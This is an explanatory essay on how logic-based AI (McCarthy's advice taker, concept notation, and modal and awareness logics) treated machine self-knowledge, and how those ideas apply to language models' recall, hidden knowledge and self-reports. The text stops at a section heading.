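# Machine self-knowledge in logic-based AI, and whether its lessons apply to language models

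## What logic-based AI meant by machine self-knowledge

Machine self-knowledge is the information that an artificial system has about itself: what it believes, what it does not know, what it intends and how it reached its conclusions. From the late 1950s, John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence, and others in logic-based AI worked out which facts about itself a program would need and how to write them in a formal language. Since 2022, experimenters have asked whether language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can report their own states and judge what they know. McCarthy's robots were mostly designs on paper, whereas language models already talk fluently about themselves, although nobody built into them the machinery that he thought self-knowledge required.

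### Two kinds of system

In logic-based AI, a system's knowledge is a set of stored sentences in a formal language, called its knowledge base. The system derives new sentences from these using rules that depend only on the sentences' form, and it acts on what it derives. For example, from "if A then B" and "A" it may derive "B", whatever A and B mean.

McCarthy presented the first design of this kind, the "advice taker", at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) describes it as a program that draws conclusions from a list of premises. Some conclusions state facts, and others are commands, which the program carries out when it derives them. McCarthy expected people to improve such a program by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it works inside. He argued that people must be able to tell a program something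 before the program can learn it.

In this small, invented example of a knowledge base, the symbol I stands for the program, x for any person, ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then".

1. Wants(I, Call(Mike))
2. Wants(I, Call(x)) ∧ KnowsNumber(I, x) → Should(I, Dial(x))
3. Wants(I, Call(x)) ∧ ¬KnowsNumber(I, x) → Should(I, LookUp(x))

If the sentence KnowsNumber(I, Mike) is added, Should(I, Dial(Mike)) follows from it and the first two lines, and the program dials. An engineer can trace the decision to those lines.

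A language model contains no such list. Its developers take a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. When the trained network processes a text, it computes further numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this for each token of the answer.

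At this stage the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on sample conversations and reinforce the answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Post-training also determines much of what the model will say about itself, including its name, its maker and how readily it says it doesn't know something. If someone asks the model whether it knows Mike's number, it produces the tokens that its weights make probable after that question. The answer may depend on whether its weights encode the number, or only on how assistants usually talk.

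Logic might still be useful here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AI researcher Robert Moore distinguished three uses of logic in the field: as a tool of analysis, as a way to represent knowledge and as a programming language. McCarthy's robot needs logic in its memory, but an analyst can use logic to define exactly what it would mean for a system to know its own ignorance without assuming anything about how the system stores information.

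### Why a robot needs facts about itself

The program cannot apply either rule about calling Mike until it has a sentence about itself saying whether it knows his number. McCarthy (2004), in *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, describes this case, in which the program concludes that it does not know Mike's telephone number and so will have to look it up. McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, had already made the general claim that a robot will often have to conclude that it cannot answer a question from memory and must look for the information elsewhere.

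*Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy, 2000) contrasts two situations that a reasoner can be in. In a bounded one, a person has decided beforehand which phenomena count. In the "blocks world" of early AI, for example, a block's position is fully described by the place or the other block it is on. In the common-sense situation, which people are in nearly all the time, the known facts are incomplete and nobody can list in advance which facts will matter. A program in the blocks world can work without knowing what information it lacks, because its designer has supplied everything it needs, but a designer can't guarantee that for a robot sent to run errands.

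McCarthy proposed treating thinking as a series of events, just as one would treat physical events such as moving furniture. Each observation or inference changes the robot's mental situation. The robot can also observe that situation up to the present moment, which is itself an event, and may conclude that it lacks the information it needs. This is harder than searching a list, because a sentence missing from the list may still follow from those on it. Showing that it does not follow requires assuming that the knowledge base is consistent, and McCarthy used Kurt Gödel's technique of relative consistency to deal with that.

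McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, takes an everyday example of missing self-knowledge from his own heating system. The upstairs of his house was too hot, though neither thermostat had a false belief about the temperature. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water and failed because a valve had stuck. The system did not know that it could not stop the flow, so it neither reported the fault nor worked around it, and the plumber came twice. McCarthy wanted a controller that would know whether its attempted actions had succeeded.

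In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) thought self-awareness was unlikely to be useful to a program that just computes an answer, and more likely to be useful to one that keeps up an activity over time. A language model replying to a single question looks like the first kind of program, but the same model working for hours as an agent, with files to edit and tools that can fail, is much closer to the second.

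### The pure logical robot

McCarthy's *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995) describes how machine self-knowledge would work. It reviews *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), in which the physicist Roger Penrose argued that AI researchers had no idea how to give a program awareness or understanding. McCarthy responded with a design for a "pure" robot, meaning one that stores everything it knows and believes as sentences of logic. He conceded that purity is inefficient, but kept it because it makes the discussion brief.

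One region of the robot's memory counts as its consciousness. The robot can reason only with sentences in this region. Its conclusions also go there, and some older sentences move to main memory to make room. The robot acts deliberately when it infers that it should do something. The action may be external, such as moving an arm, or mental, such as fetching a sentence from main memory. Certain facts about the surroundings enter consciousness automatically, as when the robot notices who has come into the room. Self-awareness works in the same way. The robot observes its consciousness, or its memory as a whole, and this adds a new sentence to consciousness.

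For Mike, the robot fetches its three sentences from main memory, then observes its memory and adds ¬KnowsNumber(I, Mike). From the third sentence it can now derive Should(I, LookUp(Mike)), and it goes to look. The derivation uses the fact about the robot's own ignorance as an ordinary premise, just as it would use a fact about the weather.

Whether such a robot would also feel anything is a separate question, which McCarthy left to philosophers. McCarthy (1995) remarked that if those who believe in qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are right, robots apparently will not need qualia to behave in any of the ways people do.

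The design requires a term for the robot itself, and the 1979 paper had ranked levels of self-consciousness by what such a term must do. At the most primitive level, a machine constantly observes or controls some of its own variables, such as the positions of its joints. At the second, its language contains a term I for a lasting object that, like other objects, has a location. At the third, I refers to one actor among others. At the fourth, "believes", "wants" and "can" apply to I, and the machine has beliefs about past situations and can imagine future ones.

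### What the robot must be able to observe

The review of Penrose contains a list of the self-observations that a robot would need. It begins with the body: where the limbs are, how the body stands to its surroundings, what state the power supply and communication channels are in. A gauge can deliver most of that. But *Notes on Self-Awareness* adds a less obvious requirement, that the machine should know how good its gauges are. In one of its formulas s is the present situation and s′ any situation:

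Knows(Machine, ∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

In one formula, a machine knows that it will be aware whenever its battery is low. If it observes that it is not aware of a low battery, it may conclude that the battery is not low. A second formula negates this rule, perhaps because a sensor has broken, and the machine can then no longer draw that conclusion. McCarthy found sentences of the form "if X happens, I will be aware of Y" quite useful, but saw little use in "I am aware that I am aware".

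Next on the list is whether the robot knows a certain person's telephone number. The robot can probably establish by simple deduction that it knows the number or that some procedure will get it. Inferring that it doesn't know the number and can't get it by reasoning raises the difficulty about consistency.

The robot should also observe its goals and intentions. Many programs keep a stack of subgoals and work through it. In *Todd Moody's Zombies*, a reply to a philosopher's paper on consciousness, McCarthy (1997) wrote that this is self-knowledge only if the stack is "observable and not merely obeyable". This distinction applies well beyond logic-based systems. For example, a robot that can observe its intention to walk home can infer that the bus timetable does not matter today, which it could not do if it were merely carrying out that intention.

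Several items concern the history of beliefs. The robot should keep a journal of physical and mental events, so that it can refer to its past beliefs, and it should observe how it arrived at its present ones. McCarthy expected most of the important beliefs to come from nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, a robot told that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion when it learns that Tweety is a penguin. Such beliefs need a pedigree, a record of how they were derived, so that the robot can revise them when it gives up a belief they depend on. Reason maintenance systems already kept pedigrees in the 1990s, but McCarthy objected that they did not keep them as sentences, so the programs could not reason about them.

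The robot should also be able to answer "Why don't I believe p?" It can store the origin of a belief with the belief itself, but this doesn't work for a belief it lacks. The answer then has to come from elsewhere, such as a journal entry showing that the robot once believed p and gave it up when its source turned out to be unreliable.

The most ambitious item requires the robot to regard its entire mental state up to the present as an object, which McCarthy called a context, so that it can step outside its present assumptions and reason about them. The list ends with the goals the robot can currently achieve and its choices for action, and McCarthy used "free will" to mean only an understanding of one's own choices.

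By McCarthy's own account, almost none of this existed. In 1979 he wrote that programs did little interesting introspection because programmers did not yet know how to make a program look at itself in a useful way. The 1995 abstract of *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* acknowledges that programs with some components of such consciousness existed, but the version he revised until 2002 still says that programs with much introspective consciousness "do not yet exist". The list is therefore a specification. McCarthy based it on what errands and conversations seem to require, and nobody had tested it by comparing a robot that had these abilities with one that lacked them.

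### Describing a mind at the right level

McCarthy expected programs to be capable of far more self-awareness than people, since a designer can make every part of a machine's memory readable by the program. In one sense language models already fit that description, because their developers can copy out every activation, but this falls short because a complete record may not be epistemologically adequate. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called a representation epistemologically adequate if it can express the information that a subject actually has in given circumstances. The positions and velocities of all the molecules in a cup of hot coffee would describe it completely, which they called metaphysically adequate, but that description is no help to someone who knows only that the coffee is hot and the cup nearly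 full.

The same test applies to descriptions of minds. McCarthy wrote that states of neurons may be good for building theories, but that no one can express in such terms what a person or robot knows about its situation. A complete table of a language model's activations is like the molecular description of the coffee. It determines what the model will do next, but someone who has the table must still work out whether the model has Mike's number. The model's later computation does draw on some of its earlier activations, so in principle it has an internal route from its state to a report of that state. We need experiments to find out whether training has taught the model to use that route when it reports on itself.

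If a system stores no sentences, an observer has to decide from outside which beliefs to ascribe to it. In his 1979 paper, McCarthy considers ascribing a belief to a machine legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Formally, B(s, p) means that the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s. McCarthy thought it impossible to define B once for all machines, so he proposed a second-order definition, a predicate β(W, M, B) that is true when B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. An observer using this definition judges a whole scheme of ascription at once, much as a codebreaker accepts a cipher because the entire message makes sense.

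By his criteria, a good scheme ascribes beliefs that include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, change for good reasons as observations come in, are as consistent as possible, and make the machine's behaviour look like a sensible pursuit of its goals. If two schemes explain the behaviour and the internal changes equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, which keeps an observer from ascribing beliefs to stones. A good scheme ascribes exactly three beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. It ascribes no introspective beliefs, since a belief that the thermostat believes the room is too hot would explain nothing more.

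The economy rule applies fairly easily to language models. Suppose a model outputs "I am not sure about this date". An observer should ascribe to it a belief about its own uncertainty only if that belief explains something that a smaller set of beliefs does not, for instance that the model goes on to check the date, and checks most often when it would otherwise have been wrong. Another of McCarthy's criteria, that a machine's assertions should be among its beliefs unless one ascribes to it a goal that involves lying, applies poorly. A language model can produce a false sentence about itself without such a goal, because similar sentences were common in its training text.

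### Self-report, introspection and confabulation

In 1979 McCarthy defined machine introspection as a machine forming beliefs about its own mental state. His simple example is a program that determines whether it has certain information and, if not, asks for it. He thought introspection was easier in principle for programs than for people, because a program's whole memory can be inspected. But a program cannot predict its own actions faster than it performs them, he argued, because it could then refuse to do what it had predicted. His definition does not require the beliefs to be true or to be caused by the state they describe. McCarthy could leave out the causal requirement because the designer of his robot builds the connection between the state and the sentence that describes it.

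With language models, the path from state to report is in doubt, and three terms help distinguish the cases. A self-report is any statement a system makes about its own states, whether true or false and however produced. Introspection is an accurate self-report caused, through an internal route, by the state it describes, though some authors require more. Confabulation is a plausible self-report that does not depend on the state it claims to describe. Suppose a model adds two numbers and, when asked how, describes carrying the one, as taught in school. The model introspected if the network did carry the one and this caused the description. If it would have given the same description whatever the network had done, it confabulated, even if the description happens to be right.

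In *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, Schubert (2005) used the term "explicit self-awareness" only for systems that hold their self-knowledge in a form that is easy to examine and interpret, can display it, preferably in ordinary language, and reason with it as they do with their other knowledge. He distinguished this from mere self-explanation, using SHRDLU as an example. SHRDLU, written by Terry Winograd around 1970, moved toy blocks in a simulated world and answered questions about why it had done so. Schubert observed that it gave reasons for its actions without really understanding its own explanations. Those explanations did come from a record of its goals. A language model displays self-knowledge in better English than SHRDLU did, but neither the model nor its developers have a list of sentences to check its statements against.

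## Beliefs as objects a program can reason about

Suppose Pat knows Mike's telephone number, and Mike and Mary share a telephone. When Pat dials Mike's number, she also dials Mary's. But she does not necessarily know Mary's number, because she may not know that the two share a telephone.

A program that writes these facts down in the obvious way, as knows(pat, telephone(mike)) and telephone(mike) = telephone(mary), can wrongly derive knows(pat, telephone(mary)). This is because logic's rule of substitution lets two terms that name the same thing replace each other in any sentence. The rule can also introduce errors into a program's knowledge of itself. Suppose the program has noted that it knows Mike's number and does not know the plumber's. If someone then tells it that Mike is the plumber, substitution makes the two notes contradict each other, although both were correct when the program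 made them.

### Concepts alongside things

The German logician Gottlob Frege diagnosed the trouble in 1892. In "Pat dialed Mike's telephone number", the phrase "Mike's telephone number" stands for the number itself, but in "Pat knows Mike's telephone number" it stands for the concept of that number. McCarthy (1979), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, turned this diagnosis into a notation for programs. Earlier logicians had formalised concepts by modifying the logic, whereas McCarthy left the logic as it was and added concepts to the objects that its terms can name. His construction has four parts:

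1. The name mike stands for the man, and telephone(mike) for the number itself, say 333-3333.
2. The capitalised name Mike stands for the concept of the man, and Telephone(Mike) for the concept of his telephone number.
3. A function denot takes each concept to the thing it is a concept of, so denot(Mike) = mike. For any concept P of a person, denot(Telephone(P)) = telephone(denot(P)).
4. Knowing takes a concept as its second argument, whereas dialing takes a number. The program writes knows(pat, Telephone(Mike)) but dials(pat, telephone(mike)).

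Mike and Mary share a telephone line, so telephone(mike) = telephone(mary). Telephone(Mike) and Telephone(Mary) are different concepts that happen to denote the same number. The rule of substitution still holds without exception, but neither telephone(mike) nor telephone(mary) occurs in knows(pat, Telephone(Mike)), so the program can't conclude that Pat knows Mary's number.

The program can still conclude that Pat dials Mary's number. It can also substitute in the first argument of "knows", so if Pat is the receptionist, it can conclude that the receptionist knows Mike's number. If Pat finds out that the two numbers are the same, suitable axioms about knowledge let the program conclude that she knows Mary's number too. The notes about the plumber no longer conflict, because Telephone(Mike) and Telephone(Plumber) are different objects even if Mike is the plumber.

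The same notation handles a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Ralph sees a man skulking about and concludes that the man is a spy. He also sees the man, Ortcutt, on the beach, but doesn't recognise him and believes he is not a spy. For McCarthy, Ralph has two concepts that both denote Ortcutt, and he believes that Ortcutt is a spy under the first but not under the second. An observer who represents Ralph's beliefs this way can work out what Ralph will do in each setting.

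In the full 1979 notation, knowledge is an object too. Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)) is the proposition that Pat knows Mike's telephone number. A program can mention this proposition without asserting it, and asserts it by writing true Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)). Treating a belief or concept as a named object that a program can write sentences about is called reification. Propositions can also nest, so Know(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike))) means that Joe knows whether Pat knows the number. If a concept of the program itself replaces both Joe and Pat, the formula means that the program knows whether it knows the number.

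McCarthy tried the notation on a small prediction. From the premises that Pat knows Mike's number and wants Joe to know it, he used his axioms to prove in about 15 steps that Joe will know it. He thought a program should store the general fact about what to do when one wants somebody else to know something, rather than repeat those steps each time. He did not commit to an account of what a concept is, and he acknowledged that readers uneasy about the word would remain so.

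### Knowing that and knowing what

Pat can know *that* Mike's number is 333-3333, and she can know *what* Mike's number is. McCarthy wrote the first with K, so that K(P, Q) means that P knows that Q is true, and the second with Know. He considered knowing what the more useful notion for AI, and he linked the two in a definition:

true Know(P, X) ≡ ∃A (constant A ∧ true K(P, Equal(X, A)))

P knows what X is if there is some constant A such that P knows that X equals A. A constant is a concept we would accept as an answer. If X is Mike's number, the digits 333-3333 are acceptable but "Mary's number" is not, even if Pat knows that Mike's number is the same as Mary's. When X is a proposition, its value is true or false, so knowing what X is means knowing whether it is true.

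The definition also needs a way to get from things to concepts. McCarthy assumed that some things, such as numbers, have a standard concept, which lets a program describe somebody whose information differs from its own. His example assumes that there are nine planets. The astronomer Johannes Kepler did not know this, but he knew that 9 is composite. So he knew that the number was composite, but not under the description "the number of planets".

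It is clear which concepts count as acceptable answers for integers, but McCarthy admitted that it is not obvious for people. Haas argued in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge* (1983) that it depends on what the knower wants to do. In his example, you and John are staying at a hotel in a strange city and get lost on a walk. John asks whether you know where you are, and you say no. You phone Mary for directions, and she asks whether you know where John is, because she needs to talk to him. You say yes and hand him the phone. "Right here" is a good enough description for Mary's purpose, but it doesn't help you get back to the hotel. Similarly, knowing a telephone number means having it in Arabic numerals, because those are on the buttons. Haas conceded that his proposal doesn't help when there is no particular task, such as when someone in a political discussion asks who the Saudi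 oil minister is.

### Modal operators and quoted sentences

The main rival to McCarthy's theory is modal logic, which adds operators such as "Pat knows that" to the language and restricts substitution inside them. Its usual interpretation, due to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, relies on possible worlds. Haas describes a version by Robert Moore in which an agent's alternatives are the situations that its beliefs do not rule out, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of them. Pat knows Mike's number because it is the same in every one of her alternatives. If she has not heard about the shared line, Mary's number differs from Mike's in some of them, which is why Pat does not know Mary's number.

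Haas found an arithmetic counterexample to Moore's test. Suppose someone knows only that Mary's number is six times thirty-one squared. That expression denotes 5766 in every possible situation, so by Moore's test this person knows Mary's number. But they can't dial it until they do the calculation.

*Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!* (McCarthy, 1997) raises other objections to modal logic. People mix several modalities in one sentence, such as "I want him to believe that I know he has lied", and they invent new ones, as when they set up an institution of owing money. McCarthy wanted a program to be able to introduce a modality as easily as a new predicate, but in modal logic each new operator changes the logic itself. He also wanted to express knowing what something is, such as Pat knowing what Mike's number is. Modal logic can express this as "there is some x such that Pat knows that Mike's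 number is x", but McCarthy expected a variable bound outside the operator and used inside it to be a nuisance. He also wanted to derive what an agent does not know, and preferred to do this by describing the possible worlds directly in ordinary logic.

McCarthy admitted that he had no proof that modal logic is inadequate, and hoped that modal logicians would take his examples as challenges. Dov Gabbay had already published a method for combining modalities, though McCarthy didn't know whether it could handle the examples. Hector Levesque already had an operator for "all I know is …", but McCarthy thought it too weak because it could not express "all I know about the value of x is …".

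Modal logic also has a computational advantage. In full first-order logic, no procedure can always decide whether one sentence follows from others, whereas many modal logics of belief have such a procedure because their languages are less expressive. For example, Emiliano Lorini and Pengfei Song (2022) presented a modal logic of belief for several agents in which a program can decide whether any formula is satisfiable, using memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length. A designer who needs guaranteed answers may accept a less expressive language in return.

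Haas chose a third approach, in which a belief is a sentence stored in the agent's memory. To describe John's belief that snow is white, the robot puts quotation marks around its own sentence and writes (believe John "(white snow)"). This solves the telephone puzzle because a sentence about Mary's number and a sentence about Bill's number are different strings of symbols, even if the numbers are the same.

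Quotation also makes it hard to express that John knows what Mary's number is. Writing that there is some numeral n such that John knows "Mary's number is n" fails, because the n inside the quotation marks is just a letter, not the variable introduced by "there is some numeral n". Haas therefore quoted each symbol separately and left n unquoted. The formula then describes a family of sentences, one for each numeral, and is true if John knows one of them. Putting "there is some n" inside the quotation would mean only that John knows that Mary has a number.

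This approach assumes that all agents write their beliefs in the same internal language, which Haas accepted as a simplification. It also lets a sentence refer to itself, which can lead to paradox, a danger McCarthy acknowledged for his own axioms. Its advantage is a definite account of belief, in which the robot believes a sentence if a standard search of its memory finds that sentence in constant time.

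### Holding a belief and being committed to it

In the possible-worlds account, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If p is true in all its alternatives and q follows from p, then q is true in all of them too. This is called logical omniscience, and no real agent has it. Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* uses chess to show how assuming it can make an agent wrong about what it knows. Chess is a finite game, so its rules determine whether White can force a win. If an agent assumes omniscience and learns that a second agent knows the rules, it concludes that the second agent also knows whether White can force a win. The second agent, reasoning the same way, concludes this about itself, though it could never carry out the computation.

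Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, separated the two things that the possible-worlds account runs together. An agent's explicit beliefs are the ones it actually holds, and its implicit beliefs are everything that follows logically from those. A small knowledge base shows what difference this makes:

1. It is Sunday.
2. If it is Sunday, the office is closed.
3. If the office is closed, Mike is at home.

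The agent implicitly believes that Mike is at home. It also implicitly believes that today is Sunday or a volcano is erupting, and that a volcano either is or is not erupting, even if it has never heard of volcanoes.

Levesque defined explicit belief with situations, which, unlike possible worlds, can make a sentence true, false, both or neither. The agent explicitly believes whatever is true in every situation that fits its beliefs. One situation that fits the three lines makes "It is Sunday" both true and false. Line 2 amounts to "it is not Sunday or the office is closed", so it is true in that situation because "it is not Sunday" is true there, even if "the office is closed" is not. The agent therefore does not explicitly believe that the office is closed. It still believes that it is Sunday or a volcano is erupting, since that is true wherever "It is Sunday" is.

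Konolige's deduction model is closer to how a program works. In *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, his 1984 Stanford thesis, an agent has a stored set of sentences and some deduction rules, and it believes whatever it can derive from the sentences with those rules. The rules may be incomplete. If the agent's only rule lets it infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A", it believes that the office is closed and that Mike is at home. It believes nothing about volcanoes, because it has no rule for adding an "or". But the model doesn't account for effort, so a conclusion that takes ten thousand applications of the rule is as much a belief as one that takes a single application.

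*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, a 1985 paper by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, introduced a logic of awareness in which an agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes the sentence and is aware of it. Awareness can depend on topics. If the agent is aware of exactly the topics in the three lines, it explicitly believes every consequence of those lines that concerns only Sunday, the office and Mike, including that the office is closed or not closed, but nothing that mentions volcanoes.

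| Sentence | Possible worlds | Levesque's explicit belief | Deduction model, one rule | Awareness of three topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is Sunday | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It is Sunday or a volcano is erupting | yes | yes | no | no |
| The office is closed | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Mike is at home | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The office is closed or not closed | yes | no | no | yes |
| A volcano is erupting or not erupting | yes | no | no | no |

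The journal version, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), stresses that agents fall short of omniscience for different reasons, which is partly why the columns differ. An agent may lack a concept, lack the time to finish a proof, or hold two beliefs that it never brings together. For the last case, Fagin and Halpern had a separate logic of local reasoning, in which an agent resembles a society of minds, each with its own beliefs. The agent can therefore believe p in one frame of mind and not p in another.

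The logic of Lorini and Song explains awareness by computing what an agent is aware of from the sentences it stores. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo pointed out a gap in how the standard awareness logics represent self-knowledge. These logics cannot express, without naming a particular fact, that an agent knows there are facts it is unaware of. They added quantifiers so that an agent could know this in general terms, as most people know that there are facts about tax law they are unaware of.

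Haas wanted a theory of the reasoning that produces beliefs, since an agent infers new beliefs one at a time and only when it needs them. To predict whether John will work out Bill's number, Haas's robot runs its own theorem prover on John's beliefs and notes how long the proof takes. If the proof takes 20 units of time, the robot assumes John will need at most 20. This works only if John is about as clever as the robot, and Haas warned that a mathematics teacher should not reason about students this way.

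### Access that depends on the question

Both distinctions apply to language models. The reversal curse is evidence that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how the fact is described. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on a fact in one direction can fail to retrieve it in the other. One of their invented celebrities was Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". A model trained on sentences that begin with her name may be unable to say who directed the film.

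This looks like Pat's ignorance of Mary's number, but Pat lacks the premise that the numbers are the same, whereas the answer to the reversed question follows from what the model learned. In the older vocabulary, the model implicitly but not explicitly believes that the director is Daphne Barrington. However, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B", so a fair test has to use a reversal that the original fact supports.

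Researchers have since worked out much of the cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which the failure came from the order of words in training, not from an inability to understand inverse relations. When the training data contained both orders, models answered forward and reversed questions with almost equal accuracy. The curse is also less fundamental than many researchers had thought. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data of a model with one billion weights and raised its success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%.

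A model that answers in both directions may still not have a single belief behind both answers. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared ordinary next-token training with methods that hide words and train the model to fill them in, using facts that the models had seen in one direction only. Ordinary training gave almost no correct reversals. On the celebrity data, one fill-in method reached 86.4% and another, adapted for models that read from left to right, reached 45%. But accuracy fell to zero with both methods when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, so the model apparently had to practise predicting that name.

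Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the models' activations and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In the left-to-right model, a simple classifier could not tell whether a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They concluded that training had probably stored the fact and its reverse separately, though they could not rule out a more complicated link that a linear method would miss. The largest model in the study had four billion weights, and much larger models might store facts differently. In the logic-based design, by contrast, a program could answer both questions from one sentence about who directed the film.

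Larger models have the same difficulty in a milder form. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer, then either had it continue the text or asked it a question. To see whether the model could use the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them.

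The failures were most common for obscure facts and for reversed questions. When the reversed questions were multiple choice, the models did no worse on them than on the direct ones, so they could recognise answers that they could not produce. Letting a model reason in writing before it answered recovered 40–65% of the facts that it had stored but could not recall directly. Haas's robot has a similar limitation. It can use a belief only after bringing it from memory into a register, so it cannot call Bill if his number is in memory but it can't retrieve it.

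### Answers that the model does not state

Some recall failures occur at the first token of an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 openly available models the first token of the correct answer to questions the models had answered wrongly. When the correct answer was at least two tokens long, the models then completed it correctly between a fifth and a half of the time. A random first token lowered accuracy.

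A correct first token also gives away information, as a first letter does in a crossword, so a correct completion does not prove that the model had stored the fact. Sok and colleagues looked for further evidence and found that the model could also correct most of these errors by reasoning in writing. Models also continued a correct beginning more confidently than a wrong beginning of the same type that had seemed equally probable beforehand. Without the first token, however, they rarely produced the right beginning, because they gave a wrong one a higher probability.

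Researchers can also look for the answer in a model's activations by training a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from them, here whether a candidate answer is correct. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) uses this idea to define hidden knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge if some method that uses its internal state ranks candidate answers more accurately than any method that uses only what is visible outside, such as the probabilities of its outputs. In three models, the internal method found more knowledge than every external method that the researchers tried, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases the internal method ranked the correct answer first, but the model did not produce it even when the researchers sampled a great many answers.

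The definition compares an internal method with *any* external one, and no experiment can try them all. A better prompt might bring out what seemed hidden, and Calderon and colleagues interpret many such cases this way. A probe is also trained separately from the model, so it may pick up information that is present in the activations but that the model never uses, just as a doctor may read a patient's temperature from a thermometer although the patient has no belief about it. An accurate probe is therefore good evidence that the information is in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model believes it.

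### What would count as a belief in a network

Haas's robot believes a sentence if a search of its memory finds it. A language model has no list of belief objects to search. The closest equivalent to an entry may be in the layers that some researchers treat as a memory of keys and values. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared a fact with its reverse in these layers. But nobody can read off a network's beliefs entry by entry.

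Without a list of explicit beliefs, implicit belief has no clear definition either, because it consists of everything that follows from them. The sentences that a language model will assert in some context probably include contradictions, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so counting them all as explicit beliefs would mean that the model implicitly believes everything. Fagin and Halpern's society of minds fits better, since it allows an agent to believe one thing in one frame of mind and the opposite in another. To apply it, one would still have to say which prompts put the model into the same frame.

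Calderon and colleagues define two standards by behaviour alone. A model *encodes* a fact if it reproduces it in at least one context resembling its training text. It *knows* the fact only if it answers every question in a set that varies the wording and asks about the fact in both directions. In each case, more than half of its gradable answers must be correct. The first standard is generous because the surrounding article may contain strong hints. The second is demanding even for people, since someone who can recite a friend's telephone number may not recognise whose it is on a list of missed calls.

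The definition of hidden knowledge gives a third standard, which requires only that the right internal measurement favour the correct answer. McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs give a fourth, which requires that a belief help explain what the system does. A fact that only a probe can find would usually not count as a belief under McCarthy's criteria.

The standards can disagree about a single fact, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a model can say where Oasis first played but names a different band when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk, it encodes the fact but does not know it, in the sense of Calderon and colleagues. If an internal measurement ranks Oasis highest for the second question, the model may also have hidden knowledge of the answer. Anyone who has to give one verdict on whether the model believes the fact must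 choose among these standards.

McCarthy's notation does not force that choice, because it attaches knowledge to a concept. The model knows the value of "the place where Oasis first played" but not the value of "the band that first played at the Boardwalk", just as Pat knows a number under only one description. This is also the more useful way to judge a self-report. If someone asks the model whether it knows which band first played at the Boardwalk, "no" is accurate as long as it cannot produce the name, even if the name is somewhere in its weights. That answer may become inaccurate once the model has reasoned in writing and found the name.

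## Perfect introspection as an axiom

A language model that cannot name a band, and says so, has reported its own ignorance correctly. Logicians have described an agent that never fails at this, about what it knows or about what it doesn't. If Kp stands for "the agent knows that p", two axioms define such an agent:

- **Positive introspection:** Kp → KKp. If the agent knows p, it knows that it knows p.
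- **Negative introspection:** ¬Kp → K¬Kp. If the agent does not know p, it knows that it does not know p.

The versions for belief put B, "the agent believes that", in place of K.

The axioms require a great deal of self-knowledge. Positive introspection applies to its own results, so an agent that knows the office is closed also knows that it knows this, knows that it knows that it knows, and so on without end. Negative introspection covers every sentence the agent does not know, including sentences it has never considered. An agent with no information about volcanoes must still know, for each factual claim about them, that it does not know whether the claim is true.

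The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example in which both axioms hold. Zoe can hear her yard but can't see it. The yard has a hen that clucks all the time, and it may also have a dog that never barks. Zoe therefore has two alternatives, a yard with only the hen and a yard with both animals. The hen is in both, so she knows about the hen. The dog is in only one, so she doesn't know whether there is a dog. She would have the same two alternatives in either situation, so she lacks this knowledge in both and therefore knows that she lacks it. In general, positive introspection holds if moving to one of the agent's alternatives never adds alternatives, and negative introspection holds if it never removes any.

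### Why belief is easier than knowledge

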